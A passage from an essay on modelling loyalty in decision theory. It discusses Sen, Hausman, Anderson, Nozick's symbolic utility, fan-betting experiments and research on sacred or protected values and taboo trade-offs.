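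Other motives could produce the same visits, but we can often tell them apart by asking what would make him stop. If he goes out of sympathy, his friend's wellbeing affects his own, so he should be content to stay at home once a nurse can cheer his friend up just as well. If he is repaying past kindness, he can stop when he has repaid it. If he hopes for favours in return, he should have stopped when his friend lost his memory. If he goes out of habit, two months at home with a broken ankle might end the visits without making him feel he had let anyone down. In practice these motives overlap. *Explaining Lifelong Loyalty*, based on a 2015 survey of British football fans, tried to separate the effect of what fans had already invested in their club from that of "identity fusion", a feeling of being one with the club.

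### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Sympathy is fairly easy to write into a utility function. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), a formal model of teamwork, defines loyalty as the degree to which a member identifies with the team and counts its welfare as part of their own utility. A loyal member gains utility when teammates succeed and also gets a "warm glow" from contributing, so helping the team serves the member's own interests.

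Amartya Sen thought this kind of account was incomplete. *Rational Fools* (1977) begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that self-interest alone moves every economic agent. Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general, and thought it fitted war and trade best. He defended it by arguing that people do not act for the good of everyone. Sen replied that this argument leaves out the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes, which lie between the self and everyone.

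Economists can also make everyone self-interested by definition, by assigning a higher utility to whatever a person chooses. Anyone who chooses consistently then maximises her own utility, whether she is an egoist or a saint. Sen called this an "enchanted world of definitions" and noted that Joseph Butler had argued against the idea in sermons published in 1726.

Sen instead distinguished sympathy from commitment. His example, which Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) discusses, is a person who learns that others are being tortured. If this makes her feel sick and she acts to stop the torture, she acts from sympathy and partly relieves her own distress. If it does not make her feel any worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she acts from commitment. Sen defined commitment as choosing an act that the person believes will leave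 her worse off than some available alternative. He also included acts that happen to be best for her, provided she would still have chosen them in some situation where they were not.

The difference can affect what people are entitled to complain about. In another of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second points out that this is the one he has. If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he has nothing to complain about. His indignation makes sense if he would have taken it out of commitment to good manners, even though it left him worse off.

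Commitment therefore separates what people choose from what is good for them. Sen went further and said that it involves choosing against one's own preferences. He made this claim easier to assess in *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), where he pointed out that a person may have goals besides her own welfare, and that she may also let something other than her own goals guide her choices. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gives the example of a passenger who is enjoying the sun in a window seat when his neighbour asks him to lower the shade so that the neighbour can play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a waste of time and doesn't want to promote it, but he lowers the shade anyway.

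Sen concluded that a single ranking cannot represent a person's interests, welfare and choices all at once. He proposed describing a person with several rankings and a ranking of those rankings. These could represent a man who has stopped visiting his friend and prefers to stay at home, but wishes he preferred to go.

### Hausman's single ranking

The philosopher Daniel Hausman shares many of Sen's complaints about economics but rejects this remedy. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) argued that economists should keep one notion of preference and study the many factors that shape it. On his view, a preference is a ranking of the options that takes everything into account, including any commitments.

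Suppose our visitor would enjoy a football match on Saturday more than sitting with his friend, but he goes to see his friend anyway. Sen can say that the visitor prefers the match and acts against that preference. Hausman says that the visitor prefers to see his friend, and that his loyalty helps to explain why. On Hausman's view, the airline passenger likewise prefers to lower the shade. He gets no pleasure from it and does not care about the game, but he thinks he should respect a reasonable request.

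Hausman's usage is the one that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs, since the theorem starts from a ranking, whatever its source. I think this usage answers the charge that expected-utility theory cannot include commitment. But if preferences include commitments, getting what one prefers no longer shows that one is better off. Hausman accepts this consequence in a later book, which argues against defining preference by either choice or self-interest. To value the visitor's Saturday, an economist might ask what he would pay to keep it free for his friend. The figure would reflect his commitment as well as his welfare, and the economist could not tell how much each contributed.

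### Anderson on valuing a person

In Hausman's ranking, the visit is still one option among others on a scale. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the idea that loyalty is about ranking states of affairs at all. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that we value people in several ways, such as loving, respecting and admiring them, and that each way calls for different conduct. On her view, acting rationally means expressing these attitudes adequately through what we do, and states of affairs mostly matter to us because of the people in them. The man wants his friend to be comfortable because he cares about his friend, and he does not care about his friend as a means of increasing comfort in the world.

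On this view, a visit to a friend expresses loyalty rather than producing it. If the visitor valued the occurrence of loyal visits, he should be willing to drop his friend whenever doing so would lead two other people to visit theirs. Most people would think that someone willing to do this had misunderstood friendship.

A modeller can avoid this result by putting the man himself into the outcome, so that "I visit my friend" has a high utility for him while "someone visits a friend" has none. Maximizing utility might then require him to abandon this friend in order to visit two others later, so the modeller may also have to specify which friend and which day. Similarly, if loyalty to a team were only a weight on teammates' welfare, a member should not mind moving to a team of equally happy strangers. To represent her reluctance, the modeller has to include her teammates' identities in the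 outcomes. After enough of these additions, the utility function reproduces the loyal person's ranking but no longer explains why she ranks things that way, whereas Anderson's account does because it starts with the friend.

Like Davis's criticism of identity terms, her objection therefore matters mainly when a utility function is meant to describe someone's reasons. But if people care about what their acts express, they should also treat acts differently even when the results are similar, which researchers can test.

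*Individuals prefer to harm their own group* reports experiments of this kind. In one, the researchers planned to give $10 to an organisation that supports abortion access and $10 to one that opposes it. American participants had to choose between adding $1 to the donation for the side they opposed and taking between 10 cents and $10 from the donation for their own side. An earlier experiment had compared equal amounts, so that both choices had the same effect on the gap between the organisations, and found that people would rather take money from their own side than give it to the other. Giving to the other side looks more like desertion, which would explain the preference, though some participants may have thought that their opponents would make better use of the money.

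### Nozick's symbolic utility

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick proposed that decision theory should separately count the value an act has because of what it symbolises, which he called symbolic utility. An act can stand for something a person values and take on some of its value, even if the act does nothing to bring that thing about. Nozick suggested that some people support anti-drug measures because the measures symbolise opposition to drugs. Evidence that the measures do not reduce drug use may therefore fail to change these supporters' minds.

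His formula for the value of an act A is

DV(A) = W_c × CEU(A) + W_e × EEU(A) + W_s × SU(A).

DV stands for decision-value, and the three W's are weights. CEU is causal expected utility, which counts only what the act would cause. EEU is evidential expected utility, which uses the probability of each outcome given that the person performs the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. SU is the act's symbolic utility.

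A strike shows how the three can differ. Suppose a striker values winning at 100 and loses 8 in wages by staying out. One striker makes little difference, so her staying out raises the chance of winning only from 10% to 11%. But her colleagues are much like her, and if she stays out, they probably will too. She puts the chance of winning at 20% given that she stays out and 5% given that she goes back. Staying out also symbolises solidarity, which she values at 50. The weights here are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

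| | Stay on strike | Go back to work |
|---|---|---|
| Causal expected utility | 0.11 × 100 − 8 = 3 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| Evidential expected utility | 0.20 × 100 − 8 = 12 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Symbolic utility | 50 | 0 |
| Decision-value | 14.2 | 7 |

Without the symbolic term, staying out would score 4.2 and she would go back. Nozick did not say how to measure the weights, so the formula predicts little until someone estimates them from her other choices.

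### Standing by a lost cause

Nozick held that symbolic utility does not follow the expected-utility formula. If a goal is worth 100 and an act has a 1% chance of achieving it, the act's causal contribution is worth 1, but the act's symbolic value need not shrink in the same proportion.

Suppose the employer announces that it will never settle, and everyone believes it. The chance of winning is now zero whatever the woman does, so staying out has a causal and an evidential expected utility of −8. Its decision-value is 0.8 × −8 + 0.2 × 50 = 3.6, and the decision-value of going back is 0, so she stays out. If the symbolic value had fallen to zero along with the chance of winning, she would have gone back.

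People stand by lost causes, and sometimes the hopelessness seems to add to the value of doing so, because supporters of a winning team have few chances to show that kind of loyalty. According to Texas A&M (2025), research on fans of the Cubs baseball team found that staying with a losing team raises their self-esteem, because they feel like better fans than those who follow whoever is winning. They also feel that leaving would let their fellow fans down.

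Symbolic value can still disappear. If all the other strikers go back to work, the woman outside the gate no longer has anyone to be loyal to, and her protest expresses something else, if anything. This change has nothing to do with the odds of winning, which were already zero.

Defenders of expected utility can reply to Nozick that if the woman stays out, she is certain to have stood by her colleagues. "Stood by them" is then an outcome with a probability of 1, so the ordinary formula gives it full weight however poor the chance of victory is. In the lost strike, the causal and evidential terms are equal and have a combined weight of 0.8, so a symbolic utility of 50 at a weight of 0.2 is equivalent to 50 × 0.2/0.8 = 12.5 units of ordinary utility. A broad model that assigns 12.5 to "stood by them" gives staying out a utility of 4.5 and going back 0, which leads to the same decision without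 a separate symbolic term.

I think this reply succeeds for the lost cause but has difficulty when the uncertainty concerns the loyal act itself. Suppose the woman tosses a coin to decide whether to stay out. On the broad model, the toss is worth 2.25, halfway between the values of staying out and going back. Her colleagues would probably not regard her as half loyal. They might think worse of her for tossing the coin than for honestly giving up, and so might she. If she ranks the toss below both of its possible results, she violates independence. The modeller can say that "stood by them because the coin came up heads" is a different outcome from "stood by them", but this is the kind of redescription that Baccelli and Mongin criticised in the case of regret. Nozick's view handles this case better because it allows the meaning of an option to depend on the whole option, including its probabilities.

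### Betting against one's own side

Researchers can use bets to measure the monetary value people place on loyalty. A supporter who bets against her own team is hedging, because if the team loses, her winnings help offset her disappointment. Someone who dislikes risk should find this attractive.

In *Betting your favorite to win*, Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018) offered supporters of US presidential candidates and of baseball, American football, basketball and ice hockey teams a hedge, a bet that would pay if their own side lost. *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, a Journalist's Resource summary of the six studies, reports that a majority preferred to bet on their own side, so the result would move their happiness and their money in the same direction. Morewedge and colleagues call the reluctance to profit from the failure of one's own side disloyalty aversion.

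Optimism is another possible explanation, since SIEPR's *What soccer fans can teach us* and other work suggest that fans' bets reflect both distorted beliefs and loyalty. Morewedge and colleagues accounted for optimism by adjusting the bets to each person's own beliefs. A week before the 2000 election, they asked more than 100 business students in Chicago how likely each candidate was to win. As The New York Times' *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate* describes, a student who gave Al Gore a 75% chance could choose between $10 if Gore won and $30 if George W. Bush won. By her own estimate, both bets were worth $7.50 on average. If she supported Gore and had exaggerated his chances out of enthusiasm, the bet on Bush was actually worth more than the bet on Gore. Optimism could explain her refusal to bet on Bush only if she was more confident in Gore than she had reported.

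In the other studies, the researchers tested further explanations and found no evidence that people feared jinxing their side or worried about reprisals. Participants also did not seem to object to profiting from other people's unhappiness, because fans were willing to gamble on the suffering of the opposing team's supporters. Describing the bet as insurance made little difference. People readily accepted hedges that did not conflict with their loyalties, so they did not dislike hedging in general.

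More people bet against their side when the payout was higher. More also did so when the winnings went to charity, according to the abstract of a talk by Morewedge (2015), *Putting All of Your Eggs in One Basket*. Donating the winnings still means betting against the team, but the person doesn't keep the money, which suggests that part of what fans dislike is the personal profit. A donation may also give them an excuse to take a bet they already wanted.

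Morewedge and colleagues think that people refuse to bet against their team because they would see the hedge as unwelcome evidence of how committed they are, as in the self-signalling models of identity. Anderson could say that betting against the team fails to express their attachment to it, and Nozick could say that it symbolises betrayal. All three accounts predict that people will refuse, but allow that a large enough payout could change their minds.

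### Turning down free money

In one of these studies, 46% of fans on their way to a college basketball game turned down a free bet that would have paid $5, or something of similar value, if their team lost.

| | Team wins | Team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | $0 | $5 |
| Refuse the bet | $0 | $0 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good however things turn out, and better in at least one case. In a narrow model, accepting dominates refusing, so no attitude to risk or belief about the game can make refusing the better option. Even a fan who was certain that her team would win should be indifferent, because she would get nothing either way. Changing the rule for handling probabilities does not help either. Cumulative prospect theory, for example, never ranks a dominated option higher.

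The same is true of a more recent model, from *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024), in which a person judges each option by both an optimistic and a pessimistic assessment of the probabilities. With suitable assessments, the model can represent a fan's reluctance to bet against her favourite team. In the paper's example, raising a payoff from $34 to $42 overcomes that reluctance. But a free $5 bet does at least as well as no bet under every assessment, so the model cannot rank refusing the bet higher if its outcomes are only sums of money.

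In a broad model, accepting no longer dominates, because "the team wins" and "the team wins after I bet against it" are different outcomes. Suppose a fan loses d dollars' worth of utility by accepting, whatever the result, and puts the chance of defeat at 40%. With a $5 payout, the bet is worth 0.4 × $5 − d, so she refuses if d is more than $2. With a $50 payout, she would refuse only if d were more than $20. The refusals therefore show that nearly half the fans valued loyalty at more than a small amount of money, which does not require a deep attachment.

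The model can also attach the loss to the winnings. A fan may not mind placing the bet but hate collecting $5 for her team's defeat. She then refuses the bet if her dislike of collecting the money outweighs the $5, whatever the chance of defeat. If the loss instead comes from placing the bet, fans should be more willing to accept when defeat is likely, because they would probably be paid. Varying the odds of a free bet would help to show which version is right and would make the broad model falsifiable.

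Some committed fans do hedge. *An Investigation of Highly Identified Fans Who Bet Against their Favorite Teams* describes people who bet against their team because they are fans, privately using the money to soften a defeat they expect to hurt. A stronger attachment makes hedging more disloyal but also increases the need for it, so we cannot assume that everyone who takes the $5 cares less about the team.

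### Friends and strangers

People may also feel loyal to individuals. *Disloyalty aversion* (Tang, Morewedge and colleagues, 2017) reports seven studies in which people were asked to bet on whether they, someone close to them or a stranger would succeed or fail. They were more reluctant to bet on the failure of someone close than on their own, but as willing to bet on a stranger's failure as on their own.

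The comparison with bets on their own failure rules out several other explanations. People who think betting on failure is unlucky or unpleasant should be at least as reluctant to bet on their own. Hedging does not seem to explain the difference either. If people were more willing to bet on their own failures because those hurt more and so are more useful to hedge, they should have been least willing to bet on the failures of strangers, which hardly affect them. The reluctance persisted when people bet in private, in several studies when betting on failure paid more, and in most studies when failure was the most likely result. Its strength depended on how close the other person was, how loyal the bettor was by temperament, and how much the bet paid.

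*Explaining reluctance to benefit from others' misfortune* (Lelieveld, Inbar and Van Dijk, 2018) found that people avoid profiting even from strangers' bad luck, which suggests that loyalty is only part of the explanation. In one experiment, 104 students in Toronto watched someone they had just met draw a marble from a bowl, and could bet up to $3 on whether that player would win. When the player was slightly more likely to win, 79% bet on a win. When the player was slightly more likely to lose, only 31% bet on a loss, and 57% still bet on a win. The difference in expected winnings was at most 28 cents.

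In Leiden, Lelieveld and colleagues asked students to guess which of two equally likely kinds of ball another player would draw. One kind would cost that player money. About 75% avoided guessing the harmful kind before the draw, but only 55% did when the draw had already happened but they did not know the result. Whether the guess was private or public made no clear difference. The researchers concluded that people half believe their guess can affect the draw, which they call magical thinking. Their questionnaire supports this only in part, because it also asked whether participants felt responsible for the other player and wanted to avoid bringing them misfortune, and someone could agree with both without believing in magic.

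The two papers' findings about strangers seem to conflict because the studies measured different things. Tang and colleagues compared betting on a stranger with betting on oneself, so a mild dislike of betting on anyone's failure would cancel out. Their evidence for loyalty is the extra reluctance when the person is close. To find out how much of this reluctance is magical thinking, a researcher could offer fans a bet against their team on a match that had finished, before they learned the result. A fan who was only afraid of bringing bad luck should accept, while one who thought the bet disloyal should still refuse.

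### How World Cup bettors felt afterwards

If supporters refuse to hedge because they expect it to make them feel bad, we can test whether it does. In *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?*, Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020) followed 94 students at the University of Warwick who named England among their three favourite teams at the 2018 football World Cup. Before each of six England matches, some students received £3, which they could keep or bet at a bookmaker's odds on England, the opponent or a draw. For the others, a coin toss decided whether the £3 was bet on England or on the opponent. All the students rated their general happiness from 1 to 7 before and after each match.

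Given a free choice, students backed England 53% of the time and kept the money 24% of the time. They bet on the opponent only 17% of the time, although a winning £3 bet on Tunisia, for example, would have paid £27. Students whose first-choice team was England were especially unlikely to bet against it.

England won three matches and lost three. After the wins, students who had backed England were no happier than those who had kept their £3, even though they had won money. After the defeats, their happiness fell by about 0.5 to 0.9 points more than that of students who had kept the money, depending on the method of analysis. Kossuth and colleagues concluded that hedging protects people from disappointment, and that fans avoid it because they overestimate how bad it would feel to bet against their team.

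The first conclusion is less secure than it looks, because people who choose to hedge may differ from those who do not. The fairest comparison is between the groups assigned by coin toss. In both analyses that left out the money students received, those assigned to back the opponent reported slightly larger falls in general happiness after England lost than those assigned to back England. Hedging looked better only after the researchers adjusted for the payments, which are what a hedge is supposed to provide. The groups were small, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Students assigned to hedge did a little better on a separate question about how happy they were with the match itself.

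The evidence that supporters were bad at predicting their feelings is clearer. Before the matches that England went on to lose, students who chose to back England rated their happiness at 4.95 on average and expected it to fall to 3.07 after a defeat. It did not fall nearly that far. Those who chose to hedge expected a rating of 5.00 and reported 5.33. Kossuth and colleagues did not ask directly how guilty anyone expected to feel about betting against England. They inferred from these forecasts and the students' choices that students overestimated how bad they would feel about being disloyal.

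Even accurate evidence that hedgers were happier would show that the other fans had chosen badly only if those fans were trying to be as happy as possible after the match. Kossuth and colleagues acknowledge that people may decide for other reasons, such as preserving an identity. Someone acting from commitment in Sen's sense expects to be worse off than she could have been. A man who spends a miserable afternoon with a dying friend, for example, has not made a forecasting error. The reasons students gave for their bets do not show whether most of them were trying to be happy or had other aims. Those who said they would not enjoy the money if the other team won were more likely to back England. Those who said they wanted to be loyal also leaned that way, but too weakly to rule out chance.

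## Values people refuse to trade

Some supporters will bet against their own team if the payout is large enough, but people often say that no sum would make them betray a friend. Someone who says this may have a price so high that nobody will ever offer it, may rank loyalty above any quantity of other goods, or may refuse to compare loyalty with money at all. Standard expected-utility theory can represent a very high price, but giving loyalty absolute priority violates the continuity axiom, and refusing to compare violates the completeness axiom.

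Psychologists call something a protected value if people say they would not trade it for other things. Researchers do not always distinguish outright refusals from extremely high thresholds for trading. *Big Data in Insurance*, a 2026 study of customers' objections to insurers' use of personal data, counts both as signs of a protected value.

### A very high price

Suppose Ruth knows a friend's secret and a newspaper wants to buy it. If a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to her and staying loyal to her friend is worth a million, she will refuse any offer below $1 million and accept any offer above it. For an extra dollar, she will also accept any risk of betraying him below about one in a million. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

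Ruth could even refuse every sum the newspaper might name and still satisfy them. Extra money usually matters less to people the more they have. Suppose that no amount of money could raise her utility by more than 100 units, and that betraying her friend would lower it by 150. She would never sell the secret outright. But if a job carried a 1% risk that she would betray him, that risk would lower her expected utility by only 1.5 units, and a modest salary could make up for it. Turning down every offer therefore does not show that she values loyalty infinitely. To find that out, we would have to know what risks she takes with it.

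### Absolute priority

Suppose no gain could compensate Ruth for any risk of betrayal, however small. She still likes money, so she ranks keeping faith and gaining a dollar above keeping faith without the dollar, and both above betrayal.

The continuity axiom requires some gamble between the best outcome (keeping faith and gaining a dollar) and the worst (betrayal) to be exactly as good to her as just keeping faith. She rejects any gamble that carries a risk of betrayal. If there is no such risk, she is certain to keep faith and gain the dollar, which she prefers to just keeping faith. No gamble is exactly as good as keeping faith, so her preferences violate the axiom.

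No utility function that assigns one real number to each outcome can represent these preferences. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and betrayal has 0, keeping faith must fall in between, say at 0.999999. A gamble with a 99.99995% chance of the best outcome and a 0.00005% chance of betrayal has a higher expected utility, 0.9999995, so the formula implies that she prefers the gamble. Raising the utility of keeping faith does not help, because for any value below 1, some gamble has a higher expected utility.

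Giving loyalty infinite utility does not work either. Half of infinity is still infinity, so Ruth would be indifferent between staying loyal for certain and staying loyal only if a coin lands heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to use richer number systems, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. A simpler solution is to give each outcome a list of utilities in order of importance.

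| | Faith | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps faith and gains a dollar | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps faith | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble: 99.9999% chance of keeping faith and gaining a dollar, otherwise betrayal | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
| Betrays her friend | 0 | 0 |

Ruth compares the first numbers and looks at the second only to break a tie. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. Keeping faith beats the gamble on the first number, so Ruth never compares the money. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that anyone who satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, ranks lotteries by such a list of numbers. Each number in a lottery's list is an ordinary expected utility, so most of the theory still applies. For example, Ruth still prefers a 1% risk of betrayal to a 2% risk.

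### Small risks to priceless things

The main objection to absolute priority is that people accept small risks to things they call priceless. Parents who say that no amount of pleasure is worth a child's life still drive their children to the beach. If the child's survival had absolute priority, they would make the trip only if it did not raise the child's risk of death at all. Everything else would matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk, which almost never happens.

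Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, which rules out trading it for ordinary goods. They note that this definition describes what the community professes, and that its members' choices may contradict it.

Someone who believes in absolute priority could reply that parents ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring them causes serious problems. A person's choices then depend on how she describes the possibilities. Suppose a parent ignores any risk below one in a million, and the drive carries a two-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, so she stays at home. But if she divides the crashes into four equally likely kinds, each has a probability of one in two million, so she ignores them all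 and goes. She is also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both are below her threshold, even if the safer route has no disadvantages.

Another reply is to give priority to what a person deliberately does rather than to what happens. Ruth's rule might be never to sell a secret, rather than to minimise the chance that it gets out. She usually knows whether she is selling a secret, so most of her options tie on the first number and she can weigh money, comfort and small risks as other people do. Most parents' behaviour fits a rule like this, since they would never sell a child but will drive one to the beach. The difficulty returns when Ruth cannot tell whether an act would break her rule. If her friend is ill and a doctor asks about his past, she may think there is a 5% chance that answering would be a betrayal. Strict priority then forbids her to answer for the sake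 of anything lower on her list.

A modeller also has to decide whether the priority belongs to a person's values or only to the way she answers questions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that both are possible, but that the choice is not neutral. If the modeller attributes Ruth's refusal to the way she answers, the model represents it only as behaviour and not as one of her basic commitments.

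### Refusing to compare

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some values are incommensurable with money because of what it takes to have them. Being a friend, for example, partly means not putting a price on the friendship. Someone who works out what a friendship is worth to him in dollars has already stopped being the kind of friend he was, so he has not discovered a fact about the friendship. Tetlock and colleagues summarise the idea as "To compare is to destroy." Anderson's view that loyalty is a way of valuing a person is similar, but Raz's argument is about the act of comparing.

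Raz's argument allows friends to consider money. A man may skip a Saturday visit to a friend to work an overtime shift. But he would probably be insulted if someone offered him the same pay just to stay away, even though he would lose the same visit and gain the same sum. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock report that people find it offensive even to be asked how much money their children, friendships or loyalty to their country are worth.

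Comparison can also fail when neither option is money. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he prefers neither. If he were indifferent, as people are between two identical cups of tea, a slight improvement to one option should settle the matter. But he would probably be just as torn if the Free French offered slightly better pay, which suggests that he was never indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. If we insist on calling him indifferent both before and after the pay offer, his preferences violate transitivity, which would require him to be indifferent between joining with and without the better pay, when in fact he prefers the better pay.

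The test does not prove that the options are incomparable, because the student may have a ranking but not know what it is, and a small rise in pay would not remove that uncertainty. Other philosophers think it is vague which option is better. Still others, including Ruth Chang, think the two are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

Whatever the explanation, a modeller can represent the gap in his ranking with several utility functions.

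| | Function that favours his mother | Function that favours his country |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with his mother | 10 | 2 |
| Join the Free French | 2 | 10 |
| Join with slightly better pay | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Serve nearby and visit her weekly | 5 | 5 |

He prefers one option to another only if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on one. Both functions rank joining with better pay above joining without it, so he has that preference. The functions order staying and joining differently, with or without the extra pay, so he has no preference between them. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general version of this result. Any ranking of lotteries, complete or not, that satisfies transitivity, independence and a form of continuity can be represented by a set of utility functions. One lottery then ranks at least as high as another exactly when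 its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

### Choosing without a ranking

The student's choice does not show whether he had a ranking. Economists can reply that he still has to stay or go, and they can record what he does as his preference. But he might have chosen differently a minute later without changing his mind about his mother or his country.

A set of utility functions needs a further rule to determine which choices are acceptable. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested that people may choose any option unless another option beats it on every function. If the Free French offer only the ordinary pay, his rule allows the student to stay, to join or to serve nearby. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed only options that score highest on at least one function, which rules out serving nearby. Levi's stricter rule makes sense if the student is willing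 to toss a coin, because a toss between staying and joining has an expected utility of 6 on both functions, more than serving nearby has on either.

Someone with an incomplete ranking can also end up worse off. Suppose the student gives up the better-paid post to stay with his mother, then leaves her to join at the ordinary pay. Neither choice goes against his preferences, but he has lost the extra pay for nothing. He can avoid this by remembering what he has already turned down.

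These rules describe a torn student better than a loyal friend. If some of the utility functions rank a friendship above a sum of money and others rank it below, both rules may permit a man to take the money. Raz's friend does not think he may take it, and he refuses without hesitation. His choices look the same as those of someone who would give up the friendship only for a very high price, or who gives it absolute priority over money.

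People who refuse money to give up a loyalty may react differently when the offer is raised. If a person would give up her loyalty for a very large sum, adding money should make the deal more attractive to her. If she gives loyalty absolute priority, adding money may not change her mind, but it should never make the deal worse. If she thinks putting a price on loyalty corrupts it, adding money may well make the deal worse.

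### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues tested how people react when others put a price on such values. Between 1991 and 1994, they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and asked them to judge 14 kinds of transaction. Five were routine, such as paying for food or a lawyer. The other nine put a price on something many people consider sacred, such as votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.48 for these taboo trade-offs and 2.68 for the routine ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists objected to the taboo trade-offs, but libertarians hardly minded, so the taboo depends on the community.

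Liberals and conservatives also said they were about a point more willing to volunteer for a campaign against auctioning adoption rights when they had just judged the list of trades. A utility function over outcomes does not explain this, because reading the list did not change whether anything was sold. The result fits Raz's idea that even thinking about the comparison can threaten a commitment, although the list may have reminded people how much they disliked such sales.

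In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on better equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought.

Readers' outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert chose Johnny over the money without hesitation and 3.43 when he did so after long thought, although Johnny got his liver both times. The pattern reversed when the choice was between two boys. Outrage then averaged 4.37 if Robert decided quickly and 3.18 if he took his time.

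Tetlock and colleagues interpret the anger at Robert's hesitation as support for Raz's argument, because the longer he compares a life with money, the more he compromises himself. But readers who believed that a life has a very high price could react the same way. People usually hesitate when two options seem close in value, so Robert's long deliberation suggests that he considers Johnny's life worth only about $1 million. Readers' reactions to the choice between two boys are more informative, because they did not object to comparing lives with each other and even expected Robert to do it carefully. They therefore cannot have regarded the value of a life as beyond all comparison.

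Other work suggests that the line between taboo and acceptable trades can move. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade they found outrageous once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to think of counterexamples to their claim that a value, such as the survival of an old forest, should never be traded. This had some effect on how absolute they said the value was. People also resolved conflicts between two protected values no differently from conflicts between other values. These findings fit a model that gives protected values a high but finite weight better than one that gives them absolute priority.

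### Offers that hardened opposition

These experiments asked people to judge imaginary cases in which they had little at stake, but Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied people involved in a real dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises they were asked about. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they opposed the compromises however great the benefit to their people. These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

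Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version asked for a painful compromise. For example, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in a two-state solution. The second version added a material benefit, in this case $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. The third instead added a symbolic concession, with the Palestinians giving up their claim to a right of return, although Israel would absorb no refugees under any version.

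When the deal included a material benefit, participants who were not absolutists showed less anger and less support for violent opposition, as a narrow model predicts, but absolutists showed more of both. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, reducing the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust by almost half and the odds that a settler would strongly support violence by three-quarters. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that anyone would carry out the deal.

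If we describe the outcomes as land and money, neither a very high price nor absolute priority explains the anger at the added benefit. In a lexicographic ranking with land first and money second, another billion dollars either makes the deal slightly better or leaves it unchanged. Raz's account explains the anger, because the offer invites people to treat the land as something for sale. *Reframing sacred values*, an article on negotiation, similarly concludes that people take such offers as insults.

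When offered symbolic concessions, however, absolutists did weigh a loss on one sacred matter against a gain on another, so they were not refusing all comparison. That fits a ranking in which several sacred matters share first place, above material goods. Ginges and colleagues concluded that sacred values need not have infinite value. To cover both results, a modeller would also have to count "sold our land" as a worse outcome than "gave up our land". This is another redescription, but it is testable, since the extra loss should appear only when an offer looks like a purchase.

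Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, but did not observe anyone accepting or rejecting a real deal. They also could not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so absolutists may have differed from other participants in how much they trusted the other side. An absolutist might have taken an offer of money as a sign of bad faith, for example. But in two of the experiments the added benefit was a life free from the threat of violence, which looks less like a bribe, and the pattern among students and settlers was the same in every experiment.

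### Selling a signature

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered 43 adults real money to contradict their own values. The participants chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, with statements ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being." For each choice, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that stated the opposite, or refuse to sell. A roll of dice then set an offer, and they sold if the offer was higher than their price.

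On average, participants put 59% of their answers up for sale. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell, and requests became rarer as the price approached the $100 limit. Berns and colleagues thought a higher limit would have made little difference, because if the refusals had come from people whose prices were just over $100, we would expect many other prices just under it. When participants answered again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer 96% of the time on values they had refused to sell, and changed their answers more often on the others.

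However, each participant received the average over all 62 items, so refusing to sell an answer cost only about 80 cents. Participants would have gained about 15 cents on average by asking for $90, so they had little reason to name a high price instead of refusing. The labourers in Odisha who turned down ten times their daily wage provide stronger evidence about large sums, though the draw also reduced the amount they gave up by refusing.

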